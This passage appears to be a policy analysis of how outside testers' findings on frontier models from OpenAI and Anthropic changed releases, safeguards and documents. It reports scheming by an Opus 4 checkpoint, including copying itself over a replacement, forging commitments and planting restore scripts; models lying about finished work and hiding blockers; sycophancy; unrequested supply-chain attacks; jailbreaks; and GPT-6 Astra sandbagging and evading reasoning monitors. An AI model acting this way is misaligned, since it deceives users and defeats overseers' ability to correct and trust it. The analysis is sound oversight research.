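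By these standards, GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of a withheld release, but not of an outside finding changing a release decision. No outside finding is known to have preceded the decision, and OpenAI reportedly discovered the problem itself.

### System cards as evidence

Most of the documents that could link a finding to a change are system cards. Developers write these themselves and can make outside testing look more influential than it was. A company that wants to appear responsive has a reason to mention every improvement that followed a tester's report, including those it had already planned. It can also describe a fix without saying how many variations of the attack still work.

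General wording makes this hard to check. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it knows partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" that the model resists jailbreaks better. It doesn't specify which problems the outsiders found, or whether its own staff had found them first. Similarly, in its announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI describes "expert-led assessments" in which the model broke out of a protected browser, but doesn't say whether the experts were its employees. If they were outsiders, this is a case where outside testing helped establish that Astra was Critical, a judgement that led to stronger safeguards and restricted access.

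System cards can also omit real effects of outside testing. A card mainly describes the released model, so it may not mention a problem that a tester found in an early checkpoint and the developer then fixed. The developer may have good reason not to describe a jailbreak in detail, and it may credit its own engineers with a fix that began with someone else's report. A card published on launch day won't cover later events unless the developer updates it.

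In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If OpenAI keeps this promise, leaving an outside finding out of a card is weak evidence that the finding did not decide the release, because OpenAI can summarise or redact what it publishes. A finding can also lead to a useful repair without deciding whether the model is released.

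Testers' own reports can fill some of these gaps by giving the date of a finding, the model version and the result of any retest. But testers seldom see how the company reached its decision, and they benefit from appearing influential, just as developers benefit from appearing responsive. The best-supported cases are therefore those in which both sides have published accounts that agree on dates and details.

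## Findings followed by a fix or another change

After testing a model, Apollo Research advised against using it at all. Apollo's and Anthropic's written accounts agree on what Apollo found, but it is much less clear whether the advice changed anything.

### Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo tested an early checkpoint for scheming. The tests, described in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, put the model in simulated workplaces where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In one scenario, another model is about to replace it, and it has the means to copy itself over the replacement. Apollo varied how hard it pushed the model:

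- With a strong nudge, the prompt gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered.
- With no nudge, the prompt only stated the goal.
- In one task Apollo also removed the goal, so any scheming had to come from something the model had learned in training.

Apollo found that the early checkpoint, when strongly nudged, schemed far more than any model it had tested before. Even without a nudge, the checkpoint schemed at least occasionally on almost every task. In the most extreme run, the model worked for a fictional livestock company and tried to lock in an animal welfare policy. It forged a legal commitment with $5 billion in penalties, drafted a fake press release, hid copies of the model under misleading names and wrote a script to restore its changes if anyone deleted them. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, partly because the model had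 set up the script incorrectly.

The checkpoint deceived people so often that Apollo told Anthropic, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think, however, that the checkpoint could cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the checkpoint Apollo tested. It said it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and attributed much of it to a problem it had not yet mitigated in that checkpoint.

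After the launch, Apollo ran the same seven tasks on the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison. With no nudge or no goal, the released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint. It did better on five tasks and worse on one. With a strong nudge, it did better on four and worse on three, and the overall scheming rate did not change significantly.

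Most people do not tell a chatbot that nothing matters except its goal, so the improvement without that instruction is probably more important for ordinary users. Even without it, the released model schemed more than any of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models that Apollo tested. A customer who writes a forceful prompt, carelessly or on purpose, could expect roughly the behaviour that had originally worried Apollo.

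The response counts as "model changed" on the outcome scale, but the evidence that Apollo caused the change is weak. According to Anthropic, Apollo confirmed a problem that the company already knew about. The case does not count as a withheld release, because there is no sign that Anthropic planned to release the early checkpoint, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was a planned product.

#### Whether Apollo should have tested the model again

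An obvious criticism of Anthropic is that it did not have Apollo test the model again before the launch. On release day, customers had Apollo's warning about one version and Anthropic's explanation of why that version had behaved badly, but no outside test of whether the explanation was right.

A second test looks feasible, though time may have been short. The forged documents in Apollo's livestock scenario are dated 29 April 2025, which suggests that Apollo tested the checkpoint about three weeks before the launch on 22 May. This is only a rough guide, because Apollo generates the dates to look believable. Repeating seven existing tasks takes much less work than designing new ones, and Apollo's whole assessment of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 took three days.

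A company cannot settle through its own tests whether it has answered an outsider's objection, even if those tests are thorough. Anthropic could say that it tested the final model extensively, since it evaluated many checkpoints during training and its system card for Opus 4 includes a long assessment of deception, sabotage and related behaviour. Apollo's comparison would have produced mixed results, and Anthropic could have looked into the strong-nudge result before the launch.

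#### Apollo's doubts about its own advice

Apollo Research later said it was still unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, which safeguards Anthropic planned to use or how strict a safety standard the company would apply. Its scenarios were also artificial, which made it hard to predict what the model would do in real use. Nor did the tests separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so, so a model that schemes in 70% of runs is not necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%.

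Some readers of the system card misunderstood Apollo's original advice, so Apollo published the wording it wished it had used. In the new version, Apollo warns that everyday users would probably experience some deception. It recommends that Anthropic find out where the scheming comes from, especially when the model isn't nudged toward it, and do more safety training before deployment. This advice is more useful to a developer than a plain "do not deploy" because it specifies what work to do, and a retest can show whether that work succeeded.

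#### Stronger safeguards for Opus 4

Other outside testers may have had a clearer effect on the same release. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures aimed mainly at biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but could not rule it out. When explaining the decision, Anthropic mentioned that several external red-teaming partners found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

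Anthropic also relied on its own tests and on trials with human participants. It does not say whether it would have chosen the lower standard without the red teamers' reports.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI is more specific about what it fixed before launching ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers several groups of outside testers who looked for ways to get dangerous biological help from the product:

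| Tester | Work | Finding | Response on record | Retest on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Tried to get harmful answers through an early version of the website | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold | OpenAI fixed each problem or decided the content was allowed | OpenAI reused prompts from the campaign in its own tests |
| UK AISI | Four rounds of attacks and fixes | Seven universal jailbreaks | OpenAI patched all seven | OpenAI promised UK AISI access for more testing |
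| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 40 hours of attacks over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | None | None |

The 16 specialists had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's safeguards before. OpenAI gave them scoring guides based on steps in making a biological weapon and asked them to score as highly as they could. They submitted one or more conversations whenever they thought the result was unsafe.

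The testers made 110 submissions of this kind. They also sent in 69 that they considered safe but thought OpenAI should look at, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Accounts that mention only 110 submissions leave out this second group, which brings the total to 179. There were 16 testers and, by coincidence, 16 submissions above the threshold.

OpenAI dealt with all 16 before the launch. In some cases it changed the product or its moderation. In others it disagreed with the tester, concluding after a manual review that its policies allowed the content. OpenAI does not say how many of the 16 it fixed.

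OpenAI used some of the campaign's material in its own testing. The model by itself responded safely to 87.9% of a set of challenging prompts from the red teamers, compared with 77.9% for the older o4-mini. OpenAI relied on separate monitors to block the answers to the remaining 12% or so. It also tested its biology monitor on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have.

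#### The seven universal jailbreaks

Before ChatGPT Agent was ready, UK AISI tested the older o3 model with an earlier set of safeguards and found seven jailbreaks. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI had to fix them before the launch.

This figure is consistent with the more than a dozen reports that UK AISI sent OpenAI in 2025. Those reports cover a longer period, up to the release of GPT-5, and each report did not necessarily describe exactly one universal jailbreak.

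This case rates "safeguard changed" on the outcome scale, and the evidence for that rating is unusually good. OpenAI states that UK AISI found the attacks, that OpenAI patched them, and that the investigation helped it improve its safeguards efficiently. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff had found the same seven attacks first. The evidence is weakest on retesting, because OpenAI said only that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing.

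Even a successful retest would not have covered every weakness. CAISI found security flaws after the launch, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

#### Findings without a clear response

The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found got past some of the product's defences, but not all. FAR.AI also warned that OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated this monitoring might defeat the whole system. FAR.AI still thought ChatGPT Agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI reports no change in response, so FAR.AI's findings are classed as "recorded only".

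SecureBio tested the product's capabilities after OpenAI had removed its refusals. On ten hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, the product answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio concluded that the product could make some tasks easier for a malicious user, for example by finding information in obscure publications.

OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability, which required stronger safeguards. The company lists SecureBio's assessment among the evaluations for this category, but attributes the decision to gradual improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. SecureBio's results support that explanation and were probably one reason for the stronger safeguards, but it is not clear that they were decisive.

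Partway through SecureBio's testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without the usual long series of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. A tester who started that day could have wrongly reported that the new product was less capable than the old one.

### gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the company's attempt to retrain the larger of the two models for biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained version did not reach its High threshold.

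According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The changes mostly made the tests harder to dismiss:

- OpenAI added training examples about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, so that the retrained model would be closer to what a determined attacker could build.
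- It added a test based on procedures that the model was unlikely to have seen in training.
- It replaced an outdated virology test with the current version.
- It explained more clearly what money and skills it assumed an attacker would have.

OpenAI declined to drop ProtocolQA, a test that puts serious errors into published laboratory procedures and asks the model how to fix them. A reviewer had objected that the test does not represent real laboratory work well enough to help decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI agreed that it was imperfect but thought removing it would leave a large gap.

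It also declined to run every test with stronger agent software, which gives a model several attempts and picks the best one. It had tried this software on some tests and expected little benefit from using it on the rest.

The second refusal is easier to defend than the first, because OpenAI had at least some results to support it. The dispute over ProtocolQA was about what the test measures, so further runs could not have settled it. OpenAI still uses the test. In September 2026, it was the only one of four tests for High biological capability on which GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, but for a model near the threshold, a disputed test could contribute to a decision to use weaker safeguards.

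The outcome scale does not fit this case well, because it ranks changes to what the public receives. OpenAI changed its tests and its written account of them, but reports no change to the models or the release as a result of the review. The closest step on the scale is "recorded only", which undervalues the review because a better test could have found a danger that the first one missed. The better tests supported the decision OpenAI was already inclined to make, and no outsider repeated them on the retrained model before the release.

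### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report also led to written changes. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, and all of Anthropic's less capable models. METR reviewed the argument using the report and some unpublished material from Anthropic.

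METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked about its own use of the model:

- The sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.
- The framing of the questions could have affected the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys.
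- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. A model might greatly speed up AI research, and create some of the same risks, long before it could do all the work. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

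METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields without people, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

METR published two versions of its review. The first assesses the report as Anthropic originally sent it, and the second covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR recommends reading the first, which is sensible because readers who had only the second would see a criticism of the corrected report and might never learn how weak the original argument had been.

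The review therefore seems to have changed a document without changing any decision. Opus 4.6 was already public, and METR agreed that the risk was very low and did not ask Anthropic to restrict the model. On the outcome scale, this is again closest to "recorded only".

Correcting a document can affect later decisions. If Anthropic had kept relying on a small survey, it might have used the same weak evidence for a more dangerous model. By August 2026, its risk report discussed how much AI was speeding up its research, the question METR had earlier said was missing. This is only modest evidence that METR's criticism influenced the report, because Anthropic had other reasons to address the subject as its models improved.

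### GPT-6 Astra and dots

The GPT-6 Astra system card's entries on tests by SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI and Apollo do not identify any change that OpenAI made in response.

One of UK AISI's findings looks like something OpenAI could fix. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can see a summary of the model's reasoning, which they might use to check for bad behaviour. In long simulated hacking exercises, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. UK AISI warned that the missing summaries could undermine any monitoring that depends on them, including monitoring it planned to use itself. OpenAI includes the warning in the card without a response next to it, so the finding counts as "recorded only". OpenAI may have fixed the problem later without saying so there.

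UK AISI also found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to follow a rule about how it reasoned, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. This is worrying because a model with such control could leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own tests and says it is investigating the cause. UK AISI's result makes that conclusion more credible, but OpenAI would probably be doing the same research without it.

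Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards and found nothing that met OpenAI's definition of a serious jailbreak. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to give help that OpenAI's policies forbid, without making it much worse at the task. This standard is reasonable because a jailbreak that makes the model's answers much worse is of little use to an attacker. But the result does not mean that the testers found nothing, and OpenAI does not list the attacks that fell short of the standard.

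OpenAI's own automated attackers did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. These attackers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. The outside teams had less access than that but more than ordinary users, since they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. This may partly explain the difference in results.

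#### Confirmation rules for dots

A clearer change came with dots, personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. They run on GPT-6 Astra and can read a user's email, make purchases and keep working while the user is away. An attacker could pose as a colleague and email a dot to ask for confidential files.

OpenAI had a group of its own staff and outsiders try attacks like this, impersonating coworkers, online shops and other automated agents. Most attempts failed, including every attempt to get a dot to send private data from a company address to a personal one. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for permission.

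OpenAI then rewrote the confirmation policy, the instructions that tell a dot when to stop and get the user's approval. It retested selected scenarios and reports that the new rules mitigated the problems in them, even when the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities. It judged this acceptable because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

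This is a "safeguard changed" case. OpenAI directly links the change to the testing but does not separate the outside testers' findings from those of its own staff. If staff found all the important weaknesses, the case provides no evidence about the effect of outside testing. OpenAI could have said in one sentence who found them, without giving attackers any useful detail.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-documented change in late 2026 comes from a tester. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a date for each stage of its assessment:

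1. On Monday 26 October SecureBio got access to the model.
2. On 30 October it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
3. On 6 November it received updated versions that were candidates for launch.
4. On 13 November it delivered its final report, four days before the release.

SecureBio tested several variants of the same checkpoint, each with different safeguards. In one, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that detect dangerous biology so that SecureBio could test the model's own safeguards. SecureBio then sent this variant a set of requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material.

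The model rarely refused, whereas earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often. A tester who had never worked with those models might have reported the low refusal rate without recognising that the new model had lost a protection.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. SecureBio ran the test both times, so this is one of the few cases in which the tester who found a problem also checked the fix before release. The fix took OpenAI at most a week. Developers have a lot of practice training models to refuse, and OpenAI had already solved this problem in earlier models.

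The danger to the public was smaller than the first result suggests, because every variant with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout. Those safeguards would have blocked an ordinary user even without the fix. The fix mattered if someone got around the classifiers, because the original model would usually have helped them. The perfect score applies only to the requests in SecureBio's test, and an attacker could try different ones.

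This case fits the rating "safeguard changed". OpenAI may also have changed the model's training, but SecureBio says the variants shared a checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, which does not support a higher rating. There is strong evidence that SecureBio influenced the change, because its finding was specific and the change addressed exactly that weakness within days. OpenAI's staff could have noticed the same problem independently that week, but if they had known about it earlier, they would have had little reason to give SecureBio a variant that still had it.

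## Findings that were overridden, came too late or could not be checked

SecureBio warned OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before the release, and the warning concerned a refusal rate that SecureBio could measure again. Testers often have only an impression that something is wrong, run out of time, or never get to test the repaired version.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted that another was a divine messenger.

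OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these testers as internal experts who spend time talking to each new model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". The case therefore shows how OpenAI weighed a qualitative warning against favourable numbers, not how it treats external testers. Some of the experts worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how many had doubts or whether any asked for a delay.

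The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' subjective doubts, and it chose to launch.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that OpenAI had partly trained the update on. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for people. OpenAI thinks training on these ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

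OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from usage data and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination and personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
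- Staff would add tests for sycophancy to the review before each launch.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its launch and give feedback directly.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, whereas in September 2026 high levels of deception helped to stop a launch. But GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on measured evaluations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would withhold a model that scored well but seemed wrong to people who had used it.

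### Warnings without a recorded response

In an older case, ordinary users gave the warning about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft tested a version of it in India in late 2022, and in November a user complained on the company's public support forum about its rude replies. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Users and journalists soon received hostile replies, and Microsoft limited conversation length within two weeks. The complaint described similar behaviour, but a forum post is not evidence that anyone responsible for the launch had read it. Microsoft may also have changed the underlying model between the complaint and the launch.

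When a developer invites a tester, there is no doubt that the developer receives the findings. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.4 and 10% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI included this result in the GPT-5.5 system card but reported no change because of it, so it counts as "recorded only" on the outcome scale.

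OpenAI had some reason not to treat the result as urgent, because Apollo found no deception on its other tests of covert action and did not think the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than earlier models. But customers still need a coding agent to tell them truthfully whether it has finished the work.

A related problem appeared in two new OpenAI models in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's admission that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". This suggests that OpenAI had not found a lasting remedy for this kind of dishonesty, but it does not establish that OpenAI ignored Apollo, because both the test and the models were different.

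### Too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, 12 days after providing the first checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

Apollo examined the model but declined to give a formal assessment of scheming, its specialism, because it concluded that developing the further experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic published this explanation and the dates of the two checkpoints in its system card, but did not say how long Apollo had access.

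Apollo could have run its existing tests and published the results with a warning, as it roughly did seven months later with GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers can compare such results with their own, but the developer also gets a reassuring figure that people may repeat without the warning. Apollo avoided this by declining, and readers could at least see from the gap in the card that the test had been too short.

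The problem had also arisen in September 2025, when Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the arrangements for outside testing of that model as "fairly short notice". Anthropic could have avoided the gap in February by inviting Apollo earlier or releasing Opus 4.6 later.

### The GPT-5.5 fix that UK AISI could not confirm

UK AISI had time to find a serious weakness in GPT-5.5 but not to confirm whether OpenAI had fixed it. AISI's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks.

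OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. According to its system card, the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. This counts as "safeguard changed" on the outcome scale, although the tester who found the flaw did not successfully retest the safeguards.

OpenAI says the final configuration blocked the serious jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns, but that statement may not cover UK AISI's attack. OpenAI's engineers may well have repeated the attack, but the card contains no result from a repeat test.

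The fix mattered because GPT-5.5 was already capable at hacking, and a jailbreak could give an ordinary user some of that help. In one of ten attempts, a version with reduced refusals completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. UK AISI, which ran the test, estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

OpenAI could probably have corrected the configuration error by sending another version. The attack had taken six hours to develop and would presumably have taken less time to repeat. But OpenAI's rules did not require a retest before release. The Safety Advisory Group used an internal version of the same report to decide that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently.

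### Results published after the release

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September and November. It had tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had planted a way in, and specialists had reviewed the design for security.

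Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the main results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. However, UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' abilities than of what a member of the public could do with them.

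It is unclear whether OpenAI had UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra before it launched the model. UK AISI finished testing on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, leaving only one full working day between. UK AISI could have passed on the main result quickly, since every run had succeeded.

The result would probably not have changed the decision. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level, and UK AISI said its results support this rating. In September, outside evidence about GPT-6 Astra had been more mixed. Irregular found that the model's success rate on its Hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of its Elite ones. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, and UK AISI's later work suggests this was the right choice.

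If OpenAI had rated the models lower, the same results would have contradicted its ratings, but not until two weeks after one launch and almost three months after the other. Late publication also affects people who defend real networks. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, GPT-6 Astra had already been in use since early September.

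An earlier UK AISI report on GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case, because OpenAI certainly had the main findings before launch. OpenAI summarised them in the system card on 3 September, and UK AISI published its full report on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task. It wrote malicious code, submitted it under false identities and sometimes argued against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs.

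The full report also included a less reassuring test of clear instructions. According to the card, explicitly ruling out the internet reduced attacks on outside targets to 2 in 500 runs. The test in the full report used the ten scenarios most likely to cause the behaviour, and UK AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about 8%. The two tests used different scenarios, so the figures do not conflict, but a customer who had only the card could have overestimated how much protection a carefully worded instruction would give.

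A developer may learn of a tester's findings before they are published. SecureBio published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 15 days after the release, but OpenAI had received the preliminary findings in October and acted on them. Readers can tell when the developer was told only if the tester publishes that date too, as SecureBio did.

### Why these findings lost their effect

Four causes recur in these cases:

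| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No metric | OpenAI had no sycophancy result to weigh against the A/B test | Turn the tester's impression into a measurement |
| A changed version | Anthropic gave Apollo a new checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first | Set aside time on the version intended for launch |
| No retest | UK AISI could not check the final GPT-5.5 safeguards | Make the launch depend on a successful retest |
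| No authority | No tester could delay a release | Require a written answer to serious objections |

A metric is often the easiest kind of missing evidence to supply. A tester who thinks a new chatbot has become too agreeable could write 200 messages in which someone announces a rash decision, send them to the old and new versions, and count how often each one approves. If the old version approved 20 of the decisions and the new one approved 90, managers could compare that increase with the A/B test results. Some harms are hard to measure this way, especially ones that develop over months of conversation, and a tester has to suspect the right problem before they can measure it.

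Changes to the model are harder to avoid, because developers keep training and adjusting it while outsiders test. If outsiders report a problem in an old version, the developer can plausibly reply that it has since fixed the problem. Anthropic said much the same about Claude Opus 4. Outsiders need access to the new version to check whether such a reply is true.

A tester without authority can get more time or a retest only by persuading the developer. Giving every tester a veto would probably go too far, since testers make mistakes, and Apollo came to doubt its own advice on Claude Opus 4. A more modest rule would require the developer to answer a serious objection in writing before launch and send the answer to the tester and the board. The developer could still release the model if it explained why the objection did not justify a delay, though the board could disagree.

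### The case for releasing with known flaws

Developers have a good argument against delaying a release until testers can find nothing wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing a model with any known jailbreak might prevent all releases. Safeguards can still become much stronger. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

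A flaw in the model also matters less if another safeguard catches the harmful answer. Outside experts who kept attacking GPT-5.5's biological safeguards could make the model itself fail. OpenAI reports that a separate classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks and that the full set of safeguards blocked them at launch. Monitoring is a reasonable way to handle this kind of flaw, as long as somebody has tested the monitor against the attack.

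The argument is weaker for flaws that make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra knowing that the model's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's. OpenAI justified the launch mainly on the grounds that its tests suggested Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and that it was extending automated monitoring to all outside use in which the model works with tools.

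Monitoring worked well against conspicuous misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When the monitor could see only the reasoning, telling Astra about the monitor made the model write less, and some attacks went undetected.

Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the models' reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, given the full record of each model's work, caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that attempted this.

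Most of these results, though, come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave, and OpenAI has better evidence that Astra can evade monitors than that it is inclined to. The decision to release Astra therefore depended heavily on the tests of its inclinations. Apollo's warning that Astra often recognised tests weakened OpenAI's first justification, and OpenAI's own results weakened the second.

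OpenAI also promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Outsiders cannot check whether this exceeded the limit, because OpenAI has not published it.

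Developers also argue that real use reveals problems that tests miss. The GPT-4o case supports this, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of full release, after weeks or months of development had not revealed it. But OpenAI had already tried a limited release, an A/B test with real users, whose ratings made the model look better than it was. A small trial is useful only if the developer looks for the right kind of harm. Here, that would have meant reading what the model said to people in distress as well as counting users' ratings.

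A trial's results also depend on who takes part. OpenAI reserves some of its models' riskier hacking abilities for verified security professionals, and it has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. These restrictions reduce the chance of misuse, but security professionals have little reason to behave like criminals, so a trouble-free trial with them is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker.

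A limited release is easiest to defend when the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even a brief mistake could affect many people. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, but that did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. It would have even less control over instructions for a biological weapon, because a user could keep and share them after OpenAI fixed or withdrew the model.
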